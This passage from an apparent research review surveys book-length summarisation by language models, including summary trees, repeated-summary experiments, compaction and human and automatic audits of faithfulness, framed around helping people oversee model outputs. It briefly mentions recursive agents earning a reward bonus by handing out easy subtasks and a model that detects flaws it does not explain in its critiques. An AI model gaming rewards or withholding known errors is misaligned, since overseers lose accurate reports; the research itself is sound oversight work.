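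A labeller who could consult the book might have caught the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred this arrangement, and they thought it would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the text.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tests something close to this on the summariser instead of the judge. Repeated merging can amplify invented facts, so at each merge Ou and Lapata gave the model original text from the document, either alongside the lower-level summaries or in place of them. They used 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, each over 100,000 tokens long, with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

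Versions that included original text beat plain merging on almost every measure. The version that most often did best kept the summaries and added sentences that a separate program had picked out as important. Replacing the summaries entirely with original text raised scores on measures that compare a summary with its source, by about ten points on one measure for the books. This is partly expected, since a summary made from copied text is likely to resemble that text. These results come from automatic scoring, which is weaker evidence than ratings by people who have read the book.

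Ou and Lapata also limited the original text at each level to about the length of the summaries. The model can use this text to check a doubtful proposal if it includes the relevant sentences. But at the top level the model still sees almost none of the book's original text, so the method improves faithfulness more than coverage.

Several members of the 2021 team then worked on helping people judge summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of summaries. Labellers who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead. But most of the source texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, and the critiques concerned errors visible in them. A critique model given only the level 1 summaries of *Pride and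 Prejudice* could not have identified the proposal as an invitation to dance.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as models grew larger. A model may therefore have information about an error that is missing from the critiques it gives the labeller.

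### Tracing a claim down the tree

A reader who doubts a claim can use the stored tree to trace it back to the book. OpenAI published some trees on a demonstration page, including one for *Romeo and Juliet*. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an online note about the project, gives the word counts for that example.

| Text | Number of pieces | Words in all | Words in each, on average |
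|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 | 25,433 | 353 |
| Level 1 summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Level 2 summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

In the final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when in the play he buys it to kill himself. A reader could check this by reading the seven level 2 summaries, then the ten or so summaries beneath the one that mentions the poison, and finally the passage itself. Together these are fewer than 1,900 words, about 7% of the play. In the passage, Romeo tells the poison to come with him "to Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee". It is unclear from this line who will drink the poison, which probably led to the model's error.

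The search also shows at which level the error entered, which helps anyone trying to improve the model. Wu and colleagues could often use the tree to work out why a summary had led to a wrong answer. But a reader has to suspect the claim first. Most people know how *Romeo and Juliet* ends, so they would probably notice the error. In a new novel, a murder at a grave would seem plausible, and few readers would look for its source.

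Some claims have no source anywhere in the tree, like the name Voldemort in the *Harry Potter* test. A labeller also noticed that a summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a *Hunger Games* prequel and one of the 40 new books, mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The prequel was too recent for the model to have seen, but the model could have seen the trilogy. In other cases, the model replaced a fictional name with a real actor's. Tracing can expose such additions because the search ends in a passage that doesn't contain the name.

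### Why training on the whole tree did not help

Comparing a model trained on the whole tree with one trained only on the first passages and their merger is a test of whether human feedback on the higher levels is useful. People who had read the books rated the two about equally. The automatic tests gave mixed results, with a slight advantage for the model trained on less of the tree.

| Test of the 175-billion-parameter model | First passages and their merger | Whole tree |
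|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 (single words) | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-L | 17.10 | 16.88 |
| BookSum, BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |

The last large model that they trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, even though it had more data. Wu and colleagues therefore used the earlier model for most of their results. They offer several possible reasons for the disappointing results with the whole tree, none of which they could confirm:

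- They did little tuning of the larger model because of the computing cost.
- Summaries get worse towards the top of the tree, and labellers agreed less with each other when the input was incoherent. Feedback on the higher levels may have been too noisy to learn from.
- Only about a third of the tasks in this stage of reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, although leaves make up most of the tree. The best model from this stage did better on higher-level tasks and worse on lower ones.

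The last reason doesn't explain why the final model scored worse at every level. The imitation-trained model and the reward model had not become much worse on the lower-level tasks, so the problem seemed to be in the reinforcement learning. The researchers could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

This is the experiment's most disappointing result for scalable oversight. It shows that a model can learn from feedback on small tasks near the start of a book and apply what it learned all the way up the tree, but not that feedback from people who relied on the model's summaries improved the final summaries. The more limited training did include one merger per book, so a small amount of such feedback may still have helped.

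Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to divide a task for itself, and whether training would work better if it generated new trees as it went. In Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, an AI agent does both. It can hand part of its task to a new copy of itself, which can do the same in turn. The copy that works on task X receives the reward

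R(X) = s(X) + λ × (the average of s over the subtasks it handed out)

Here s measures success from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for subtasks that succeed. Because the bonus uses the average, an agent can't increase it just by handing out more work.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including answering questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. Training used a window of 32,000 tokens and transcripts of up to about 60,000, so a single copy could not read the longest ones whole. They found that agents trained this way could handle tasks that exceeded a model's window. They also gave every depth of the tree the same total weight in training, so that the numerous small tasks would not dominate. This makes the shortage of leaf tasks a somewhat less convincing explanation for the trouble in 2021, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

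Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged the subtasks on these transcripts, so the result doesn't show that people could supervise such a process. An agent can also earn the bonus by handing out easy questions that miss most of the problem. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) therefore bases part of the reward on how much of the task the subtasks cover, and finds that this helps most when the subtasks depend on each other. But its measure of coverage requires a verifiable task, and nobody has a complete list of what the summaries of a novel should cover.

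## Experiments with repeated summaries: what each round removes or changes

In the 2021 book experiment, whole-book summaries were worse than the summaries at any single step, but the experiment did not show how much of the drop in quality came from repeated summarising. A 384-token summary leaves out nearly all of a novel even if its writer has just read the book. To measure the effect of repeated summarising, researchers have to compare a summary made in several rounds with one of the same length made directly from the source.

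### People summarising medical papers

In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) compared repeated summaries with direct ones, all written by people. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker shortened an abstract to about 1,000 characters. Another, who saw only that summary, shortened it to 500, and the chain continued through 250 and 125 to 64. They ran eight chains for each abstract. For the control group, workers wrote eight summaries of each abstract at each length, always from the original text.

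A 125-character summary loses a lot to its length limit in either group. But the one from the chain has also passed through three earlier people, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of repetition:

loss from repetition = loss in the chain − loss in the control group

A chain of summaries alone could not separate the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of shortening, because every round also shortens the text. Keeping the length constant would not have helped, since workers could have copied the text.

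The researchers tracked key phrases, such as "mortality" or a sample size, by matching words. They also tracked facts, which are short statements of the information in an abstract about the participants, treatment, outcomes or conclusion. People judged whether a summary captured each fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it.

Chain summaries kept fewer key phrases than control summaries at every length, though the gap narrowed in the shortest ones. They also captured fewer facts fully, and contradicted more of them as the chain went on. Conclusions had the largest losses, with the share captured fully more than 15 percentage points lower in the chains, or about 25 points lower according to the paper's introduction. Outcomes also had large losses, while peripheral details such as study length had smaller ones. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% of the facts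 that chain summaries captured fully, compared with 13% in the control group, while facts about the participants made up 29%, compared with 14%.

This result is surprising because the instructions at every step were to convey the most important information. The likely reason is that a conclusion depends on several parts of a text at once, whereas a worker can copy the number of participants without understanding anything else. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed after adjustment for smoking and other factors. This finding became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the paper.

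Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how likely information in one summary was to appear in the next. This probability rose from round to round for key phrases but fell for facts, so the simplest model, which assumes a constant survival rate, fits neither. The probability for key phrases would rise if some phrases always looked worth keeping and the others dropped out early. The difference between phrases and facts also means that counting key phrases can make late summaries look better than they are, since a summary can keep "coffee" and "mortality" but reverse the relation between them.

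Summaries written from the best of the previous round's eight summaries kept most kinds of fact at least as well as summaries written from the abstract, although they still kept conclusions less well. The researchers suggest that a clear text by another layperson is easier to condense than an abstract full of jargon. This benefit may be smaller for language models, which handle jargon well.

Workers who did well in a quiz on the topic lost fewer facts than others when they had the original abstract. Their advantage was not significant in the chains, perhaps because earlier workers had already introduced the errors. If the same is true of summary trees, using a stronger model only for the upper levels would achieve little.

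### A similar control for language models

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the same effects in language models, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. The rules of each game fit in a 300-character note. A test model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with such a note and 0.6% without one. In the main experiment, eight copies of a model made one attempt each, in sequence, and each wrote a new 300-character note for the next. For comparison, a single copy made eight attempts and kept its full history.

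All six models learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain had got about as far as the single copy had after four. Liu then changed one condition at a time:

- When each new copy received the full record of earlier attempts, the chain did as well as the single copy. Switching copies therefore cost nothing.
- When each copy still received only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could read the full record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. This held for the two stronger of the three models in this comparison.

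Most of the loss therefore came from writing notes from earlier notes, and less from the length limit. One model's notes contained 47% of a game's rules when it could read the full record, and 24% when it could not. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list of what was confirmed and ruled out made little difference.

Summarising these games differs from summarising ordinary texts because the rules don't appear in the record. A model has to infer them by comparing several attempts, and an observation that seems trivial in one attempt may matter when compared with another. The result is therefore better evidence of how repeated summarising affects themes spread over many passages, like the brother's resentment in the earlier example, than of how it affects facts stated outright, where the loss may be smaller.

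### Chains that relay, rephrase or translate

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news story about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this for 100 steps in each of 100 separate chains. The task is a loose kind of summarising, since the model has to choose what matters but has no length limit.

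An average of 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed at about nine. Some details were evidently much more likely to survive than others. If all had the same chance, a third surviving 20 steps would imply about a 95% chance of surviving each step, and probably none would be left after 100 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, supporting evidence and expressions of doubt soon disappeared.

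People who read the final versions found them more polished and credible than the original, but remembered fewer facts. This is bad for oversight because the text becomes more convincing while losing the details that would help a reader question it.

Two other chain experiments did not involve summarising. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, told models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not facts. They wanted to know whether texts that started out different would end up alike. For each property, they fitted a line:

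value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 8 and s is 0.2 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, the attractor is 10 years. One round then takes a text at 20 years to 12, and a text at 5 years to 9.

Perez and colleagues found such attractors for every combination of model, task and property. The attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. It was weaker for tasks that left the model less freedom, so continuing a text changed it most and rephrasing changed it least. Summarising leaves more freedom than rephrasing because the model also chooses what to omit, so summaries may drift somewhat more than the rephrased texts did.

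The experiments also showed that results after one step do not reliably predict results after many. On one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tests a summariser only on single passages could miss a similar drift in a tree with many levels of summaries.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did measure factual accuracy, but mainly in translation. Small models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus in the text had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. As in the medical chains, a key phrase (here, the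 number) remained after the fact it belonged to was lost.

Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest with Thai. In chains that passed through four other languages in each round, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues also give an average gradient for each language, but these figures can't be average losses per round, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times.

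The models in this study had only seven to nine billion parameters, and translation creates errors that summarising in one language avoids. Stricter instructions preserved more facts, as did a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. When the models rephrased texts instead of translating them, facts were still disappearing at round 100.

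### Several rounds of compaction

Compaction replaces an AI agent's working history with a summary when its context window fills up. As the agent keeps working, the system eventually has to summarise that summary along with the newer material.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested recall of facts after a single round of compression. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then tested the model on 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest.

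The 40% figure is hard to believe. It implies that the summary contained about 800 facts, in less than four characters each. In another test in the same paper, the same model answered no questions correctly after much milder compression, by factors of 5 to 20. The best of four models answered only 15% correctly at a factor of 10. These lower figures are more plausible.

Their test with several rounds tracked project decisions instead, such as retrying a failed request seven times when the usual limit is three. They placed 20 such decisions in an 88-turn conversation, summarised it, simulated more work and summarised again. The table gives the average of five runs. The last two rows are calculated from the figures above them.

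| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compression | 9× | 17× | 31× |
| Decisions kept | 91% | 62% | 46% |
| Compression added in this round | 9× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| Share of remaining decisions that survived this round | 91% | 68% | 74% |

The later rounds compressed the text much less than the first but lost more decisions. The length limit, rather than repetition itself, could explain much of this loss. The first round could mostly remove filler, but by the third, the original 23,000 characters had shrunk to about 740, enough for around 13 decisions at the length of the paper's examples. Zahn and Chana did not have the model compress the conversation by a factor of 31 in one step, so their results cannot show how much of the loss came from repetition.

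In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, with most of the loss in the first round. They generated ten long conversations about software projects and wrote 1,146 questions about them. In each round they cut the text to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work. A small model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly from the original conversations, 43.2% after one round and 36.8% after three.

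The model also got 11.8% right with no text. After subtracting those points, its score was 40% of its starting value after one round and 32% after three. So the first round removed 60% of the usable information, and each later round removed only about 11% of what was left. Facts in the first summary usually stayed in later ones. Users' general preferences survived better than details of particular projects or bugs, probably because they came up repeatedly. However, the new text may have distracted the model from facts that were still in the summary, so these figures don't measure the effect of summarising alone.

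The two studies show that there is no standard loss per round. The first round kept 91% of the 20 distinctive decisions tracked in one study, but only 40% of the mostly incidental facts tracked in the other, which had over a hundred per conversation. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) found that over longer periods, details continue to disappear as agents rewrite their memory, and that a fluent answer can hide the loss.

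### Summaries compared with access to the source

Another way to measure what summaries lose is to compare them with a system that can return to the original text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the text outside the model's context window. The model writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and call other copies of a model to read them. Because the recursion works on the source instead of on summaries, the model can go back to a passage for details that become relevant later.

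They compared this with an agent that reads until its context window is full, summarises and continues. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer to each question is spread over a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify and count almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare almost every pair of entries. The scores below are out of 100.

| System using GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
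|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input in tokens | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Reads everything at once | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Works from summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Queries the source | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The drop from 70.5 to 0.1 is weak evidence that summaries, though useful for finding a few facts, are useless when every line matters. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when it read the full list, which took up about an eighth of its window. A summary that keeps 90% of the entries in a list would keep only 81% of the pairs, but the low score reflects the difficulty of comparing so many pairs in one pass. A program that works through the pairs systematically avoids that problem.

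BrowseComp-Plus is a better test of summaries because its documents could not fit in the window. The gap was about 21 points, but some of it may come from the choice of models, since the very small GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries while the larger GPT-5-mini handled the calls in the other system. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the gap was about 7 points (38.0 versus 44.7).

Searching the source seems to matter more here than recursion. A version that could search the documents with programs but not call other models scored 88.0, and an existing coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.0. Recursive calls helped more on tasks that used every entry, but they can also go wrong. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models and reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and a large increase in tokens used.

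### From chains to summary trees

Each summary in the medical chains covered facts from a single abstract, but a summary tree that merges ten summaries has to fit facts from ten passages into one. A merger may therefore lose more information than a step in a chain that shrinks the text by the same factor. Merging also gives the model more chances to attribute one passage's events to another passage's characters, the kind of error that readers in the 2021 experiment ranked as the most serious.

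But merging can also protect information. A fact mentioned in several of the summaries has several chances to survive. The model may also connect a detail in one summary to an event it explains in another, which it has less opportunity to do when the chain starts from a single short text. None of these experiments measured how much these gains offset the extra competition.

The results apply more directly to incremental updating. Dennis and colleagues added new material after each round of summarising, so the second and third summaries had to cover both the previous summary and the new text, as a running summary does. But they stopped after three rounds, whereas a novel in the earlier example needed 58 updates, which is closer to the chains of 50 and 100 steps. A tree for an average novel has only four rounds, so it corresponds to the early part of a long chain, where Ghafouri and Ferrara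 found that details disappeared fastest.

Many novels now fit in a single context window, so researchers could run the 2019 comparison on whole books. The same model would write one 384-token summary directly from the book and another through a tree, and readers would check both against the same list of facts and themes. If the direct summaries were clearly better, developers would have a strong reason to give the upper levels of a tree more of the original text, as Ou and Lapata did. That change would help little if the two were equally good, because most of what a tree loses would then be due to the summary's length limit.

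## Audits of book-length summaries: omissions, invented facts and coherence

In an audit, a checker looks for faults in a finished summary. The faults they can find depend on what they have read. Someone who has read only the summary can notice that a character appears without explanation, but can't tell whether the model invented him. Finding that out requires knowing the book, which takes many hours to read.

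### Coherence, judged from the summary alone

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, had people judge the coherence of machine-written summaries of books and films, including summaries by the 2021 OpenAI model. Three people rated each summary as a whole from 1 to 5, and their agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for short news summaries. The ratings depended more on bad grammar than on gaps in the story.

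Goyal and colleagues asked annotators to mark specific errors in summaries, a few sentences at a time. Agreement between annotators on whether each passage contained a coherence error was 0.69. The most common problems were characters who appeared without introduction, references to events that the summary had not mentioned, and abrupt changes of scene. For example, in a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Mr. Lorry explains where the heroine's father is, but the reader never learns who Mr. Lorry is.

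Chang and colleagues audited GPT-4 in a similar way in 2023. They collected 100 books from the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 summarise each by hierarchical merging and by incremental updating. Four experienced proofreaders who had not read the books marked everything that confused them and wrote down their question about it. They marked 353 errors in the hierarchical summaries and 840 in the incremental ones. When they reviewed each other's marks, they upheld 79.7%. Nobody looked for errors that the first reader had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

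| Type of error | Hierarchical merging (per 100 sentences) | Incremental updating (per 100 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event with key details missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
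| Grammar, spelling or ambiguous wording | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The columns add up to about 13 errors per 100 sentences for hierarchical merging and 22 for incremental updating. Incremental updating has about 1.7 times the error rate but 2.4 times the raw count. Its summaries were apparently longer, which accounts for some of the difference in counts.

The first three rows, all kinds of omission, make up more than half the errors under both procedures. But they include only omissions that a reader can detect from the summary alone. Such a reader won't notice if the model drops a whole subplot or invents an ending that fits the rest of the story. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, because the books were too long for the methods they knew of, but they noticed some errors in passing. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character in *A History of Burning*, and GPT-4 gave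 his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

The proofreaders also compared the two summaries of each book. They preferred the incremental summary for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the hierarchical one in 11%. They preferred the hierarchical summary for structure, by 59% to 35%, and also overall, by 54% to 44%. Some of them were evidently willing to accept a less coherent summary for more detail, though they could not tell whether the extra details were right.

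To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight types of error. Human reviewers agreed with 78.2% of the errors it marked, almost the same share as for the proofreaders' marks. Their score, BooookScore, is the percentage of a summary's sentences in which GPT-4 finds no error. With passages of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 for hierarchical merging and 78.6 for incremental updating. With passages of 88,000 tokens, it scored 90.3 and 90.9. A book of 190,000 tokens has 93 of the smaller passages but three of the larger ones, so the running summary is updated twice instead of 92 times. At least for this model, the number of updates seems to have caused the incoherence.

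### Claims checked by people who had read the book

The people who rated the 2021 model's summaries had read the books, but they gave each summary only an overall score. For *FABLES*, 14 readers judged individual claims about 26 mostly recent books that they had read for pleasure. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 divided the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could search the text of the book, marked each claim as faithful, partly supported, unfaithful or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could.

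Checking all five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, not counting the time spent reading the book, and cost $200. For two of the books, a second reader checked 115 claims and agreed with the first reader on 91%.

| Model | Tokens per passage | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
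| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus, the best model, made about 23 claims in an average summary, and roughly two of them were at least partly wrong. At most five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout.

These figures can't isolate the effect of merging, because the models differ as well as the passage lengths. But they don't suggest that fewer rounds of merging are enough to make a summary faithful. GPT-4 Turbo often received a whole book at once, while GPT-4 merged summaries of about 60 passages for an average book, and their summaries were about equally faithful.

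The researchers analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% were wrong about the state of a character or relationship, and 32% about an event. In one summary, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the novel. A novel rarely states that something did not happen, so such errors are hard to catch by looking for a contradicting sentence. Readers could refute half of the unfaithful claims only by reasoning indirectly from the text.

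The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events. The readers didn't try to list everything that was missing, so these figures are probably too low.

Some errors arose because the researchers had not removed front and back matter, such as dedications and author biographies. Every model except Claude 3 Opus sometimes treated this material as part of the story. One summary focused on themes of the digital age in a book with no modern setting, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. Hierarchical merging can make this worse. If the last passage contains only back matter, the merging step treats its summary the same way as a summary of part of the story.

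### What automatic checkers miss

At about $40 a summary, human checking of this kind is too expensive for routine use. *FABLES* therefore tested models as checkers on 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of which the readers had marked as unfaithful. It scored the checkers by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims that a checker flags with the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and is 1 for a perfect checker.

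| Checker | What it read besides the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages from a keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The human reader's quotations | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

Calling every claim unfaithful would have scored about 0.17, so the keyword search helped very little. The readers' quotations were not much better, partly because they often use "she" where the claim gives a name. These checkers date from early 2024, and a current model given the whole book may do much better. But any checker given only a few short extracts will have trouble with claims that depend on the rest of the book.

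Many studies of long summaries use smaller, specialised programs instead, because they are cheap. A common method takes each sentence s of the summary, finds the K most similar sentences in the source, and adds the text around each to make passages d₁ to d_K. The program M then rates how well each passage supports the sentence, and the best rating counts:

score(s) = the largest of M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)

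The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. This works when a single passage supports the whole sentence. But a sentence near the top of a summary tree may combine material from chapters 2 and 30, and then each passage supports only part of it.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six such programs on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They edited summaries in seven ways that preserved the facts, for example by replacing words with synonyms or turning a statement into an equivalent negative one. A reliable program would give the same score before and after each edit. All six programs' scores changed to some extent, and several programs were especially inconsistent on the negative statements. The programs were also less reliable on claims that resembled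 many parts of the source, as the general statements in a book summary often do. Including more of the surrounding text helped in some fields, but no program was consistently reliable.

### Adding source text when summaries merge

Ou and Lapata used some of these programs to evaluate their repair for hierarchical merging, which either adds source sentences to the lower-level summaries or replaces the summaries with them. The table shows results for books with the larger Llama 3.1 model. SummaC, one of the six programs that Mujahid and colleagues tested, compares a summary with the source. PRISMA compares the summary's facts with those in an expert's summary. For the last column, Ou and Lapata checked every claim about one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*.

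| What the model merges | SummaC | PRISMA | Correct claims about one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 39.1 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries and source sentences | 37.6 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Source sentences only | 41.6 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

SummaC ranks the three versions in the reverse order of the manual check, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the version with the most errors.

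The manual check is limited evidence by itself. Its percentages for the first two rows would fit 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22, so the improvement may amount to three claims. PRISMA covers all 194 books and gives the same order, but adding source sentences raised the score by a modest 3.4 points for books and 1.5 points for court documents. Even with the repair, more than a quarter of the claims about the novel were wrong or unsupported by the text.

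Replacing the summaries entirely with source passages worked badly because a few passages can describe a single event, while summaries of the same length cover several. The resulting book summaries often included casual dialogue and scene descriptions. In a related test with the smaller model, Ou and Lapata quadrupled the room for source passages at each merge. The PRISMA score rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 the model got with both summaries and passages.

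### Themes, events and details

Another way to find omissions is to list the important facts in advance and count how many the summary contains. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, did this for 16 recent novels. They cut each novel into passages of 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o sorted the key facts in each passage into three levels. A root is a central theme or main idea, a branch is a supporting idea or event, and a leaf is a specific detail. (Leaves here are facts, not the passages at the bottom of a summary tree.)

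Six models then read each novel in full and wrote summaries in answer to questions. Each question was about one of the passages. Analytical questions were about meaning, and narrative questions were about events. GPT-4o checked how many of the passage's key facts each summary contained.

| Level of fact | Recall, analytical questions | Recall, narrative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 85% | 87% |
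| Branch | 50% | 52% |
| Leaf | 17% | 25% |

The models wrote each summary directly from the book, so this loss of detail happened in a single step. It isn't necessarily a fault, because an average passage had about three roots, eight branches and 16 leaves, and a summary has to leave out most of the details. But an overseer can't conclude that a detail missing from a summary is also missing from the source. Longer answers did not contain noticeably more of the facts, so allowing the models more words might not help.

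Deng and colleagues also found that only 55% to 58% of the sentences in these summaries were faithful. Of the errors, 95% were unsupported additions and 5% misreported something in the passage. They conclude that models' errors tend to be plausible but unfounded additions.

That conclusion may be too strong. The models had read the whole novel, but GPT-4o checked their sentences against only the 4,000-token passage that the question came from, so it could have counted a true statement from another chapter as an unsupported addition. There was a good reason to use short passages, since GPT-4o's judgements matched those of experts 91.6% of the time with the passage, compared with 52.9% for an earlier method that used the full text. But *FABLES* reported much higher rates of faithfulness using readers who knew the whole book, which is another reason to doubt that nearly half of the sentences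 were unfaithful.

### Which parts of a book a summary draws on

The models in this study included more details from the ends of novels than from other parts. For narrative questions, they included 31% of the leaf facts from the last fifth of a book, compared with 22% to 24% from each of the other fifths. Readers in the *FABLES* study said that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and about 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's overemphasised the ending. These two models processed the most text at once.

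Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, looked for this pattern in newer models. They had nine models with very large context windows, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels. Each model worked sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. Another model read one chapter at a time and picked out the summary sentences that described it. Its F1 was 0.80 on four novels that two experts had matched by hand. The method shows where a summary's content comes from but doesn't check whether it is accurate.

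The Wikipedia plot summaries used as the human comparison skipped 22% of chapters. GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the other seven models between 29% and 45%. The models' averages include summaries written from memory. The models skipped 27% of chapters on average with the full text and 42% without it. GPT 5.4 also wrote longer summaries than the Wikipedia editors, which gave it more room to mention every chapter.

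Nearly all the models gave more weight to endings than the Wikipedia editors did. On a scale where 0 is the start of a novel and 1 is the end, the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary refers to a point at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but Hicke and colleagues also found that the model summaries concentrated on the final part of the book in a way the human summaries did not.

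The models emphasised endings more when they had the full text than when they worked from memory, so the emphasis seems to come from how they process a long input rather than from what they learned about the books in training. However, an ending may deserve more space than Wikipedia's editors give it.

Hicke and colleagues also examined attention in a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter with the most attention was among those described by the summary sentence in 86% to 95% of cases. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, the figure was only 25% to 33%. This suggests that the model's attention is less likely to focus on the right chapter in a longer book, but the evidence is limited to four novels and one small model.

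### Whether to split a book at all

Many models can now fit a whole novel in their context windows, so splitting the book is worthwhile only if it produces a better summary or makes the summary easier to check.

Splitting the text seemed to help Llama 3.1. Ou and Lapata compared merging summaries of a text's sections with a single reading of as much text as fitted in the model's 128,000-token window. For books, merging scored 42.2 on PRISMA and the single reading scored 35.2. In the manual check of one novel, the two methods had almost the same share of correct claims, so merging may have helped mainly with coverage. The single reading was also at a disadvantage because the longest books did not fit in the window.

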